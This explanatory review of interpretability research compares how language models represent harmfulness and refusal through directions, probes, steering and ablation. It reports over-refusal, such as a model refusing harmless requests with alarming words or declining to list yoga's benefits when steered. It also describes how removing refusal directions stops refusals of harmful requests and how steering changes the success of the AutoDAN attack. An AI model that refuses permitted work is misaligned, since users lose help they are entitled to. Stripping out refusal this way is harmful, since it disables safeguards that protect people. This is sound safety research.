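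Latent Guard did worse on data from other sources. On ToxicChat, a set of messages from real users, the Qwen2 version correctly classified 34.0% of the unsafe messages and 80.1% of the safe ones, compared with 47.2% and 92.6% for Llama Guard 3. The Llama 2 version caught 72.7% of the unsafe messages but wrongly flagged 64.7% of the safe ones. High accuracy on a test set of only harmful prompts can hide this kind of error.

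On an OpenAI moderation dataset, the Qwen2 version recognized 21.5% of the sexual content, compared with 92.4% for Llama Guard 3. Adding a small number of examples from the same domain, such as 50, to the harmful center raised the figure to 94.1%. This gain suggests that the original center covered only some kinds of harm. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions differ more between risk categories than refusal directions do.

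Parts of the comparison may favor Latent Guard, because the researchers added refused SORRY-Bench requests to the pool for its harmful center, and the answered harmful requests in the test also came from SORRY-Bench. Llama Guard 3 was trained on many kinds of harm and was not adjusted to these test sets. The researchers say the comparison may instead be unfair to Latent Guard, because Llama Guard 3's training data is much larger and broader.

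### Token position and layer

Zhao and colleagues derive the harmfulness direction from the last token of the instruction and the refusal direction from the last token of the prompt. The two directions differ in token position as well as concept, so a low cosine similarity between them could partly reflect the difference in position.

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) calls low similarity between a direction from the template and one from an ordinary word "architecturally favored". In the four models tested, activations at the token where the template ends and the model's answer begins vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions. At ordinary words, the figure is more than 33 in the three models for which it is reported. A direction from the template token therefore lies in a narrow part of the space, which a direction from an ordinary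 word may barely overlap. Having so few dimensions also raises the similarity expected by chance. On OLMo 3 7B, unrelated directions at the template token reached cosines of up to about 0.41, whereas the usual formula for thousands of dimensions gives less than 0.02.

In the same study, the measured similarity between harmfulness and refusal depended heavily on the choice of tokens and examples. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the cosine between the harmfulness direction at the instruction and a refusal direction at a later token was 0.16. When both directions were taken at the instruction token from overlapping sets of prompts, it was 0.977. The overlapping sets nearly guarantee a high cosine, so 0.977 doesn't show that harm and refusal are the same thing. The 0.16 doesn't prove they are separate either, because the two directions were taken at different tokens. A fair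 comparison takes both directions at one token and uses prompts from all four cells, so that neither position nor the choice of prompts separates them.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, came closer to such a comparison by also reading the model's answers. For the prompts, they used the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts for both directions and changed only the token they read activations from, so the cosine between those two directions measures only the effect of position. For the answers, they averaged activations over the first 32 tokens and used a different contrast for each direction. The harmfulness direction was the activations for harmful answers minus those for harmless ones, and the refusal direction was the activations for refusals minus those for harmful answers.

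At layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B, the harmfulness direction from the prompt lined up with the one from the answer, and the two refusal directions lined up with each other. The harmfulness directions were nearly perpendicular to the refusal directions. This is much better evidence of separation than the prompt-side cosine, because directions agreed across positions only when they represented the same concept. The result depends strongly on the layer, though, and at layer 12 all four directions lay along roughly the same axis. Zhao and colleagues got their best steering results on the closely related Llama 3 8B at layers 9 and 11, near the depth where Chua and colleagues found the concepts hardest to tell apart. A claim that harmfulness and refusal are separate should therefore specify which layer it applies to.

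Chua and colleagues report the same four-direction structure in five model families, and they extended their analysis to Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. This partly addresses a limitation of the study by Zhao and colleagues, who tested only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and describe their result as an existence proof. Chua and colleagues also trained models to activate both directions together on harmful requests, which cut the average attack success rate by a factor of 4.67 on Llama 3.1 8B. The training also rewarded explicit refusals of harmful requests, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of joining the two directions.

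*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) measured harm and refusal signals at each layer of a multilingual model. The cosine between the harm direction and the change in activations that accompanies refusal never exceeded 0.10. Harmful and harmless requests were furthest apart at layer 9, while the change that accompanies refusal grew in size from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. Even at layer 9, the harm separation was weak, with a standardized difference of 0.95, or an AUROC of about 0.75 if the scores are normally distributed. A poorly estimated harm direction will have a low cosine with almost anything, so the difference in layers is more informative than the low cosine.

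The directions for harm and refusal also differ in multi-turn conversations. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports weak cosine similarity between them and calls them "partially distinct". In most settings, directions taken from the end of the instruction separated the classes better than those taken from the end of the prompt.

### Repeating the reply-inversion task

Reblitz-Richardson repeated the steering part of the reply-inversion task on two newer models. Adding a harmfulness direction flipped 33% of the answers on Qwen 2.5 14B and 23% on Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama result did not hold under a stricter control that compared the harmfulness direction with random directions of the same length. In that test, the harmfulness direction flipped no answers and pushed them slightly toward "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim only on the Qwen result.

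A large enough vector can disrupt a model's answers regardless of what the vector represents, and a small one can have no effect even if its direction is correct. An earlier attempt by Reblitz-Richardson found no effect because of the vector's size. The test should therefore include random vectors of the same length, a range of strengths, and both harmless and harmful requests. It should also report how often the model gives neither of the two permitted answers.

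### Alarming words and over-refusal

Over-refusal shows that a model can refuse without a harm signal, but the wording of the request may cause the refusal. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) varied harm and alarming vocabulary independently in prompts to Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with 120 prompts for each of the four combinations. The researchers fixed the word list and the labels before seeing any results. The model still refused every harmful request when the alarming words were removed, and the harm probe's score stayed at 0.98. It also refused 59% of harmless requests with alarming words, although their average harm score was only 0.23. In a regression of refusal on both factors, the weight was 5.12 for harm and 2.20 for wording.

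The low cosine in that experiment came largely from the harmless requests with alarming words. A refusal direction estimated from over-refused XSTest questions will partly represent vocabulary, so it will look less like harm than one estimated from balanced examples. This is less of a problem for Zhao and colleagues' cosine, since they mainly used refused harmful requests for the refusal center and kept the over-refused questions for testing. It does affect the over-refusal evidence. A model that refuses because of a word such as "strangle" can refuse without relying on harm, but this doesn't show that harm and refusal are separate when no such word is present.

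The experiment used a much smaller model than the others, and this model refused 100% of harmful requests, so alarming words could not raise that rate any further.

### Harm as a cause of refusal

A strict double dissociation requires that an experimenter can change a model's judgment of harm without changing its refusals, and change its refusals without changing its judgment of harm. Zhao and colleagues' steering experiments support only the second condition. Their refusal direction changed refusals and left the judgment of harm mostly intact, but their harmfulness direction changed both. This is what one would expect if the judgment of harm is an input to the decision to refuse. The evidence for the first condition comes from cases where the model treated requests of similar harmfulness differently. On Qwen2 and Llama 2, adding the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals than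 adding the refusal direction did. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the harm signal alone may not be sufficient for a refusal in some cases.

Sparse autoencoder features also support a distinction between harmfulness and refusal. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of seven kinds of harmful request, they found 20 features that strongly affect refusal. They treated the features that appeared on all seven lists (seven in Gemma and ten in Llama) as refusal features, and the rest, which were particular to some kinds of request, as harm features.

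Turning down the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Turning down random features reduced it by 5% and 19%, although the random set was 100 times larger. The refusal features were most active on the template's closing tokens, and some harm features responded to words such as "bomb" inside the request. These positions match the two in Zhao and colleagues' study, which used a different method.

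However, the rule used to separate harm features from refusal features would mislabel a feature that represented harm in general. Such a feature would appear on the lists for all seven kinds, so the rule would call it a refusal feature. The search also started from the ten features at each layer that point closest to the refusal direction, so it would miss a harm feature pointing elsewhere. The experiment shows that topic-specific features feed into shared ones, but it is weaker evidence that the shared ones don't represent harm.

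Reblitz-Richardson tested how much of a model's moral judgment feeds into refusal, using OLMo 3 7B and 42 pairs of matched requests that called for opposite moral judgments. The experiment copied activations from one request in each pair to the other, but only along chosen directions for moral content, and measured how much of the full effect remained. With 16 directions, 66% of the effect on moral judgment remained, but only 24% of the effect on refusal. Copying along the harm direction alone kept 33% of the effect on refusal. Refusal in this model seems to respond to harm and to little of the other moral content, although with so few pairs the confidence interval for a related measure of the gap included zero.

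In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, the refusal and judgment effects were about equally large (85% and 79%), and the harm direction alone accounted for 59% of the refusal effect. Removing the refusal direction also lowered the model's accuracy on moral judgments from 75% to 60.4%, while removing random directions left it at about 75%. In OLMo, removing the refusal direction changed accuracy by only about two percentage points. Moral judgment is broader than judging whether a request could cause harm, but the difference between the models shows that refusal can be separable from judgment in one model and entangled with it in another.

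*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a strict double dissociation, but between a different pair of abilities. Impairing a model's ability to write harmful content left its refusals intact, and impairing refusal left that ability intact. Removing the weights that support harmful writing also made the model refuse prompts that only asked it to explain or detect harm. The researchers suggest that a model may fall back on refusing when it can't produce an answer. If so, more refusals after an intervention don't by themselves show that the model now represents the request as harmful.

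Zhao and colleagues interpret the average cluster score as "belief," but it measures how close an activation lies to two averages. In the reply-inversion experiments, steering along the related direction can make a model treat a harmless request as harmful. This is close to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's condition that a representation must be able to misrepresent. The results don't show that the model uses the same representation when it judges harm in a long conversation or while carrying out a multi-step task.

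## Testing whether all refusals share one direction

A language model may decline a request because the request is dangerous, leaves out information the model needs, or asks for something the model cannot do, such as describing a photo the user never attached. Researchers had studied only dangerous requests when they first concluded that a single direction controls refusal.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and concluded that a single direction mediates refusal in each. Removing one difference-in-means vector sharply reduced a model's refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. With the vector added, one Gemma model declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

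The vector may be necessary and sufficient for refusing harmful requests without being the only such vector. If refusal requires both of two signals, removing either one stops it, and if either signal alone can trigger refusal, adding either one produces it. The method also computed many candidate vectors for each model and kept only the most effective, so it was designed to return one. Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof rather than a careful study of how best to find such a direction.

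### Several directions for refusing harmful requests

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimization instead of averaging activations. A direction counted only if adding more of it steadily raised the model's chance of refusing and removing it stopped refusals of harmful requests without changing the answers to harmless ones.

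The optimized directions had fewer side effects than the difference-in-means vector. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 unmodified, 52.8 with the difference-in-means vector removed and 56.7 with the optimized direction removed. The difference-in-means vector therefore seems to represent something besides refusal.

The researchers then looked for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. They describe such a region as a cone:

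r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0

Here the b vectors are at right angles to each other and n is the number of dimensions of the cone. The λ values cannot be negative because a negative amount of a refusal direction would work against refusal. They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, all from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They sampled 256 directions from each cone, and as the number of dimensions rose, more of the samples had little effect, especially in the smaller models. Five is therefore a rough figure for the number of dimensions in the region.

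All of these directions concern harmful requests. They show that one type of refusal can have many directions, but not whether refusals for different reasons have different directions.

### Why right angles do not guarantee independence

Removing a direction v from an activation leaves the amount along a perpendicular direction r unchanged at that layer, but it can change the amount along r at later layers. Suppose an activation is (2, 5), where the first entry is the amount along v and the second is the amount along r. The next layer adds twice the first entry to the second, which gives (2, 9). If an experimenter removes v before that layer, the activation becomes (0, 5) and the layer leaves it unchanged, so the amount along r is 5 instead of 9.

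Wollschläger and colleagues observed this in practice. They found a refusal direction exactly perpendicular to the difference-in-means vector, and removing either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions a and b are representationally independent if, at every layer examined,

cos(h, a) = cos(h without b, a) and cos(h, b) = cos(h without a, b)

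where "h without b" is the activation when b has been absent from all the earlier layers too. In other words, removing one direction must not change how strongly the model expresses the other.

Several refusal directions came close to this standard when each was checked against the difference-in-means vector and the directions found before it. Each had a clearly larger effect than a random vector, though directions found later had smaller effects. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of them together weakened refusal more than removing one. Optimized input text could also suppress one of these directions, so it isn't only an artifact of intervening on activations.

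Two directions could meet the standard and still share a mechanism later in the model. They could leave each other unchanged but both feed a third direction that produces the refusal. Removing both would then have a larger effect than removing one, as the experiment found. The researchers also acknowledge that they optimized every direction toward the same target responses, which may have limited how different the mechanisms could be. *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell*, a forum update on experiments with models of about 9 billion parameters, describes two nearly perpendicular refusal directions for two categories of harm. Its researchers say they cannot yet prove that geometrically distinct components are causally distinct.

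### Eleven kinds of non-compliance

Joad and colleagues compared refusals that have different reasons. They used 11 sets of prompts from four datasets:

| Group | Kinds of request |
|---|---|
| Safety and content policy | General safety (two sets), hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics, unqualified professional advice |
| Limits of the model | Unsupported tasks, such as transcribing audio, and questions that treat the model as a person |
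| Missing information | Incomplete requests and indeterminate ones |
| Over-refusal | Requests from XSTest, which pairs unsafe questions with harmless ones that sound alarming |

For each kind, they computed a difference-in-means direction from 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 that it should answer. The last set is less distinctive than its name suggests because its positive examples, according to the study's appendix, are the unsafe XSTest questions. Its direction therefore separates unsafe requests from harmless ones with similar wording.

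Joad and colleagues describe cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 as typical for Gemma 2 9B. Of the 55 pairs in their table, 18 fall in that range, 26 are higher and 11 are lower:

| Pair | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Hate speech and help with crimes | 0.92 |
| Indeterminate and unsupported requests | 0.80 |
| Hate speech and indeterminate requests | 0.56 |
| Hate speech and incomplete requests | 0.42 |
| General safety (WildGuardMix) and incomplete requests | 0.13 |
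| XSTest and incomplete requests | −0.06 |

Clustering the directions by cosine similarity produced two groups, one for safety and content policy and one for missing information and the model's limits. The XSTest direction fell into the safety group. Each category covered many subjects, such as politics, health and technology, so topic alone is unlikely to explain the groups.

The source of the prompts may explain part of the pattern. Ten of the kinds took their harmless prompts from WildGuardMix, and five of those took their other prompts from CoCoNot, so any difference in style between the two datasets enters all five CoCoNot directions. CoCoNot's safety direction has an average cosine of 0.64 with the dataset's four non-safety directions, compared with 0.24 for the WildGuardMix safety direction. Some of that gap could reflect different kinds of unsafe request, but a shared dataset style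 would also produce it.

### The noise ceiling for a cosine

A cosine of 0.6 means little until an experimenter knows what two estimates of the same direction would give. Each estimate is the true direction v plus an error from the choice of examples:

r₁ = v + e₁ and r₂ = v + e₂

Let n be the number of examples in each class, and let tr(Σ) be the total variance, the variance within a class summed over all entries of the activation. Each class mean adds tr(Σ)/n to the expected squared length of the error, so the two classes together add 2·tr(Σ)/n. If the two samples are separate, their errors are unrelated and the dot product r₁ · r₂ averages |v|². The squared length of each estimate averages |v|² + 2·tr(Σ)/n. The expected cosine is therefore about

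|v|² / (|v|² + 2·tr(Σ)/n)

This is the noise ceiling, the cosine to expect when the two directions are really the same. Suppose the total variance is eight times |v|²:

| Examples per class | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.33 |
| 32 | 0.67 |
| 128 | 0.89 |
| 512 | 0.97 |

With 32 examples per class, two estimates of the same direction could reach a cosine of 0.67, so a measured cosine of 0.6 would be close to the ceiling. Dividing by the ceiling gives 0.6 / 0.67 = 0.9, an estimate of what the cosine would be without sampling error. If the two directions have different ceilings c₁ and c₂, the divisor is √(c₁c₂).

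An experimenter can measure the ceiling on cosine similarity with a split-half check. They randomly divide one category's examples into two groups with no prompts in common, compute a direction from each group, and take the cosine between the two directions. They then average the result over many random splits. If the groups are smaller than the samples in the main comparison, the check will understate the ceiling.

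Using the same harmless prompts to estimate both directions raises their expected cosine, because both estimates then contain the same error. In the example above, with 32 prompts per class, two unrelated directions would have an expected cosine of about 0.17 instead of 0.

To check that their directions were stable, Joad and colleagues repeatedly drew 32 prompts per class from the same category. The average cosine between the resulting directions was between 0.96 and 0.99 for every category, so sampling noise cannot explain cosines of 0.4 to 0.6.

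Some of these resamples must have overlapped. The filtered hate speech and professional advice sets had only 47 and 48 prompts to decline, so any two samples of 32 from either set share at least 16 prompts. But even if the two samples shared half their error, a measured 0.98 would correspond to a true ceiling of about 0.96.

The more serious limitation is that a split-half check within one dataset doesn't measure differences between datasets. When the researchers computed the direction separating refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones in both a large training pool and XSTest, the average cosine between the two datasets' directions was only 0.70. So a cosine of 0.6 between two kinds of refusal from different datasets is not far below what a single kind can show across datasets. Cosines of 0.1 to 0.3 are much harder to explain by dataset differences.

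The study also computed one direction from refused harmful requests and another from refused harmless requests, subtracting answered harmless requests from each. The two directions had a cosine of about 0.10. Their split-half values were 0.92 and 0.77, so noise doesn't explain the low cosine. But the first direction contains harm as well as refusal, so the difference between them may partly reflect the separate harmfulness direction.

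### Similar effects when steering

Despite their different angles, the 11 directions had similar effects when Joad and colleagues added them to activations. They measured the refusal rate on requests the model should decline and the over-refusal rate on requests it should answer. The results for Gemma 2 9B at four increasing strengths were as follows, with each cell showing the range across directions:

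| Strength | Missing information and model limits: refusal / over-refusal | Safety group: refusal / over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 89–95% / 20–24% | 93–97% / 21–29% |
| Second | 91–96% / 38–40% | 95–99% / 56–82% |
| Third | 94–100% / 47–71% | 99–100% / 96–100% |
| Strongest | 98–100% / 88–97% | 100% / 98–100% |

At the strongest setting, all the directions look alike because the model refuses nearly everything. At the second setting, the safety directions cause much more over-refusal than the non-safety directions, which reach similar levels only at the third. Both groups may therefore follow roughly the same trade-off, with the non-safety directions needing a stronger setting to reach the same point. Joad and colleagues describe the near-identical results in their main table as the high-strength limit of curves that still differ at moderate strength.

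The results at the weakest setting are difficult to interpret. The prompts were selected so that the unmodified model would refuse half of each class, but in a similar run on Llama 3 8B it refused 44% of one class and 26% of the other. The labels used to select the prompts evidently did not match the later judgments, so low over-refusal at the weakest setting doesn't show that steering reduced it. The direction for incomplete requests in Qwen 7B was an exception to the general pattern. At the strength used in the main comparison, it left both rates near 50%, while the other directions pushed them to at least 90%.

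The directions still differed in how the model refused. When asked about stealing money from an old lady, Gemma replied that it was an AI and not capable of stealing if it was steered along the direction for questions that treat it as a person, and that it did not understand if it was steered along the direction for incomplete requests. A language model judge sorted 25 responses per direction by the reason given. Gemma cited a limit of the model in all its refusals along the unsupported-task direction, and safety in all those along the professional advice direction. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where the direction for questions that treat the model as a person most often produced safety refusals (48%).

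The researchers also rewrote prompts to change the reason for refusing but not the topic, then computed new directions. Turning safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals that cited such limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three rewrites that changed the reason to safety produced gains of only four to seven refusals, and the other two rewrites produced none.

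An experiment that records only whether the model refuses would miss these differences. Similar refusal rates under steering are therefore weak evidence for one representation, especially when the rates are close to 100%. The angles can instead overstate the differences, since directions that are far apart can still trigger the same behavior.

### What remains after removing a safety direction

Removing a direction had different results from steering with it. Joad and colleagues removed one safety-derived direction from Gemma and tested the model on 47 requests of each kind that it had originally refused. Refusals of hate speech, help with crimes and inappropriate topics fell to zero. Gemma still refused 45% of indeterminate requests, unsupported tasks and questions that treat it as a person, and 34% of incomplete requests.

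More than half of the non-safety refusals, but not all, therefore depended on the safety direction. This is more consistent with refusals having a shared component plus components specific to each type than with a single direction or several unrelated ones. On the same non-safety requests, the figures for Llama and Qwen were between 11% and 49%. These are harder to interpret because the researchers selected the requests using Gemma's behavior, and the other two models might have answered some of them even with the direction intact.

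A separate test shows that the effect of removing a direction can depend heavily on the examples used to find it. In Gemma, removing the direction for the WildGuardMix safety category reversed 2% of refusals across a mixed set of requests, while removing another safety direction from the same dataset reversed 76%. The first result alone would have looked like evidence that safety refusals have nothing in common with other refusals.

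Joad and colleagues also report that a direction mixed from all 11 kinds suppressed refusal broadly, reversing 70 to 87% of refusals depending on the model. Those figures match the strongest individual results in the appendix, and the Qwen figure matches the result for a direction derived from WildGuardMix alone. On average over repeated random samples of prompts, the mixed directions reversed 27 to 79% of refusals. These results are evidence of a shared component, but the 70 to 87% figures overstate how reliably one mixed direction captures it.

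Sparse autoencoder features also suggest that different kinds of refusal share a core. For each of 11 kinds, the researchers listed the 1,000 features, out of 16,384, whose activity differed most between refused requests and answered harmless ones. At each of three layers, between 878 and 893 features appeared on all 11 lists. Other features appeared on only one or a few lists.

An overlap of nearly 90% is hard to reconcile with directions that are almost perpendicular, and the length of the lists may have inflated it. Only a few features are active on any token, so fewer than 1,000 may differ meaningfully for a given kind of refusal. The rest of each list would then be filled with features that differ little or not at all, and these could easily be the same ones each time. Comparing only features with a clear difference would be more informative.

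### Comparing refusals on matched requests

The most direct way to reduce differences between datasets is to write their requests together. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) created 213 sets of four requests with the same topic and format. In each set, one request asks about something fictional or unknowable, one asks for something unsafe, and the other two are closely matched versions that the model should answer. For example, the first two requests can both ask for a phone number, one for an invented person and the other for a real person whose number is private.

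Subtracting each matched version gives one direction for refusing from lack of knowledge and another for refusing on safety grounds. Their highest cosine at any layer was between 0.70 and 0.79 in six models, of which three were standard chat models and three had been further trained to refuse for both reasons. It was 0.71 in the standard version of Gemma 2 9B. In the same model, Joad and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.30 between the direction for WildGuardMix safety requests and the direction for either unsupported or indeterminate requests. The two studies used different categories and layers, so matching may explain only part of the gap. Choosing the layer with the highest cosine also favors a high value in the first study.

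Son and colleagues then measured how much of each direction lies along the line halfway between the two. They obtained a shared length of 0.92 to 0.95 for directions of length 1, and a remainder of 0.32 to 0.39. These numbers follow entirely from the cosine c:

shared length = √((1 + c) / 2) and remainder = √((1 − c) / 2)

With c = 0.75, the formulas give 0.94 and 0.35. Even two perpendicular directions, with c = 0, would have a shared length of 0.71, so a large shared length is not separate evidence of a common mechanism.

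Probes transferred better from safety refusals to knowledge refusals than the other way around, a difference the cosine can't show. A probe trained to separate unsafe requests from their matched versions was 80 to 86% accurate on the knowledge requests, but a probe trained on the knowledge requests was only 58 to 63% accurate on the safety ones, where chance is 50%. The safety requests were harder to classify, but probes trained on them still reached 82 to 86%, so difficulty explains only part of the drop. Testing transfer in only one direction would therefore have suggested either one category or two, depending on the direction.

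## Testing whether all kinds of harm share one direction

A racist post, ransomware and a scheme for dodging taxes are all harmful, but a model may represent them differently. Most work on this question uses either the questions or the categories from CatQA, a set of 550 harmful questions from *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* by Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024). CatQA has 11 categories, such as hate, malware and privacy violation, each with five subcategories of ten questions.

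### Splitting a category vector into two parts

Let v be the difference-in-means vector for one category of harm and g a vector for harm in general, computed from examples of every category. Dividing g by its length gives ĝ. Projection splits v in two:

shared part = (v · ĝ)ĝ

remainder = v − (v · ĝ)ĝ

Removing the part of a category's direction v that lies along the general harm direction g leaves a remainder. This remainder estimates the type-specific part of the category and is always at right angles to g. For example, if the unit vector along g is ĝ = (1, 0) and v = (3, 4), then v has length 5 and its cosine with g is 3/5 = 0.6. The shared part is (3, 0), with length 3, and the remainder is (0, 4), with length 4. The shared part accounts for only 9/25, or 36%, of the squared length, so by this measure the category is mostly type-specific despite its cosine of 0.6. Two categories that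 each have a cosine of 0.6 with g, and whose remainders are at right angles to each other, have a cosine of 0.36 with each other.

If g is the average of all the category vectors, it includes the vector it is being compared with, which raises the cosine between them. Even if 11 categories had vectors of equal length at right angles to each other, each would have a cosine of 1/√11 ≈ 0.30 with their average. An experimenter can avoid this by comparing each category with the average of the other ten.

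The choice of harmless examples also affects how similar the directions look. *The Pain Axis* (2026), which studies how models represent pain, reports a cosine of 0.12 between a pain direction and a fear direction when the baseline for pain included fearful sentences. With one neutral baseline for both directions, the cosine was 0.58. Similarly, comparing every category of harm with the same harmless prompts makes the categories look more alike than comparing each with harmless prompts on its own topic.

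### Fifty-five probes and one main direction

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained a linear probe for each of CatQA's 55 subcategories on Llama 3.1 8B. They read the output of attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, because it gave slightly better results than the residual stream. Each probe learned to separate ten harmful questions from ten Alpaca prompts.

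They then measured how many dimensions the 55 weight vectors span. Singular value decomposition finds perpendicular axes for a set of vectors, and each singular value σ measures how far the set extends along one axis. The effective rank K is the smallest number of axes that covers a share τ of the total:

K = smallest m for which (σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σₙ²) ≥ τ

With τ at 95%, K was 1 at every layer except the second-to-last. If the vectors are equally long and every pair has the same cosine, a K of 1 means that cosine is about 0.95 or higher. On this measure, all 55 kinds of harm have nearly the same direction at those layers.

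The shared direction may represent something other than harm, such as the phrasing of the questions. All 55 sample questions that Bhardwaj and colleagues printed begin with "How can I", while Alpaca contains many kinds of instruction. A probe that detected this phrasing would do well in every subcategory. Some of the words that most activated the probes also have no obvious connection to harm. The top ten words for the weapons probe at layer 16 and the data theft probe at layer 19 had nine in common, including "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman". When Shah and colleagues combined the probes and tested them on harmful prompts from another dataset and on math problems, average accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.65.

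A low rank also describes only the directions the probes found. Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a second set of probes, which still had an average accuracy of about 0.87. These new directions were also largely shared, with one axis covering at least 84% of their total at every layer. By contrast, *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that removing one direction and refitting showed the harm signal to be concentrated along that direction. Differences in prompts, models or the part of the layer examined could explain the disagreement.

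Removing the main direction had little effect on Llama's behavior. The model gave safe answers to 89 of 100 harmful prompts before the removal and 91 after it. Removing all 55 directions also gave 91. Steering, which subtracted a multiple of the main direction while keeping the activation's length fixed, raised the share of safe answers to 100% at the best setting. It also cut the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated attack on a model's safety training, from 94% to 50%. On Qwen2 7B, the attack succeeded every time with or without steering, and steering in Llama's residual stream gave no consistent improvement.

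These results don't show that the main direction represents harm. Singular value decomposition leaves the sign of a direction arbitrary, so subtracting the direction could move activations toward or away from harm. An answer also counts as safe whether the model recognized the request as harmful or became less able to help with it.

### Harm directions and refusal directions by category

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction for each of the 11 CatQA categories. On Qwen2 7B, the harmfulness direction for hate had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those of the other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction. Harmfulness directions also varied more than refusal directions for the other categories and models.

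Some of this contrast may come from where the researchers read each direction. They took refusal directions from the end of the chat template, where even unrelated directions can have fairly high cosine similarity. Sampling noise can also lower the cosine similarities between harm directions, since CatQA has only 50 questions per category. Computing a noise ceiling would show how much the noise lowers them.

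Steering gives stronger evidence that the harm directions differ. In the reply-inversion task, where the model answers "Certainly" or "No" when asked whether a request could cause harm, Zhao and colleagues subtracted several directions from harmful requests in the hate category:

| Direction subtracted | Hate requests that Qwen2 then answered with "No" |
|---|---|
| Hate | 100% |
| Adult content | 100% |
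| Average over all categories | 52% |
| Political campaigning | 32% |

If harm were one direction, the average should have worked about as well as the hate direction. But the average may have had less effect partly because it was shorter. Eleven equally long vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.6 have an average 0.8 times as long as each one, and the researchers added the vectors without rescaling them. Rescaling all the directions to the same length would remove this difference. The result for adult content is harder to attribute to length, and it suggests that two categories that people treat as separate have much in common in this model.

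Of the three models, Llama 2 had the most similar directions for different kinds of harm. Its version of Latent Guard, the classifier built on the harmfulness direction, also recognized 80 to 94% of the harmful text in each category of an OpenAI moderation dataset, compared with 20 to 51% for Qwen2's. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a more unified representation helps a classifier generalize. This is plausible, but the Llama 2 version also flagged most of the safe messages in another test, so part of its advantage may come from flagging too much text.

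### Steering with the remainder

Zhao and colleagues' results do not show what the type-specific part does on its own. Park and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They computed a vector for each of the 11 categories from its matched pairs, and a general harm vector from 100 pairs spread across all the categories. At every layer, they removed the general vector from each category vector and added what remained to harmless Alpaca prompts. They then measured how many more prompts the model classified as potentially harmful in the reply-inversion task, and how many ordinary requests it refused.

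The remainders for hate and adult content raised harm judgments the most in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects. The other five (malware, economic harm, fraud, political campaigning and financial advice) had little or none. Park and colleagues compared the order of the categories between models with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated:

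| Models compared | Ranking by harm judgments | Ranking by refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Llama | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Gemma and Qwen | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Llama and Qwen | 0.89 | 0.59 |

The remainders that make a request seem harmful are largely the same across models, but the ones that cause refusals vary more. The adult content remainder caused the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but ranked fifth in Llama. Only the rankings are comparable across models, because Qwen needed a steering strength of 0.6 and the other two needed 0.25.

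In Qwen, the two effects came apart:

| Remainder added | Increase in harm judgments (percentage points) | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 60.6 | 1.0% |
| Illegal activity | 5.1 | 7.1% |

The hate remainder often changed the model's judgment but almost never its behavior, which fits the evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate. The evidence about refusal is limited, however, because all four percentages are consistent with a sample of 99 prompts, in which 1.0% is one refusal and 7.1% is seven. Within each model, the categories that raised harm judgments most also tended to cause the most refusals, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.94.

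Park and colleagues gave every remainder the same length before adding it. This makes the categories comparable, but it hides how large each remainder is in real prompts. A category with a cosine of 0.95 to general harm has a remainder only 31% as long as its full vector, and steering would enlarge it to the same length as the others. The experiment therefore shows what effect a remainder can have, but the effect may be smaller when a model reads an actual harmful request.

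### Effects at later layers

A remainder is perpendicular to the general harm direction only at the layer where the experimenter computed it. Later layers can mix the two, as they can with the perpendicular refusal directions. Steering with a remainder can therefore increase the general harm component at a later layer, even though it adds none at the original layer.

Park and colleagues tested for this effect by adding a remainder at one layer, at the last token of a harmless instruction. They then measured how much this changed the cosine between the activation and the general harm vector at each later layer. As a control, they added five random directions that, like the remainders, were at right angles to general harm. Most remainders raised the cosine more than the random directions did. The increase was usually largest when they intervened in the middle or later layers, and it grew with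 steering strength. At the highest strength, the added vector was 60% as long as the activation, so natural prompts may show a much smaller effect.

Estimation error could also contribute. If the measured general harm vector has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true one, removing it leaves part of the true vector behind, and rescaling the remainder to full length enlarges that part. Computing the general vector from a second set of prompts and removing that as well would help rule this out.

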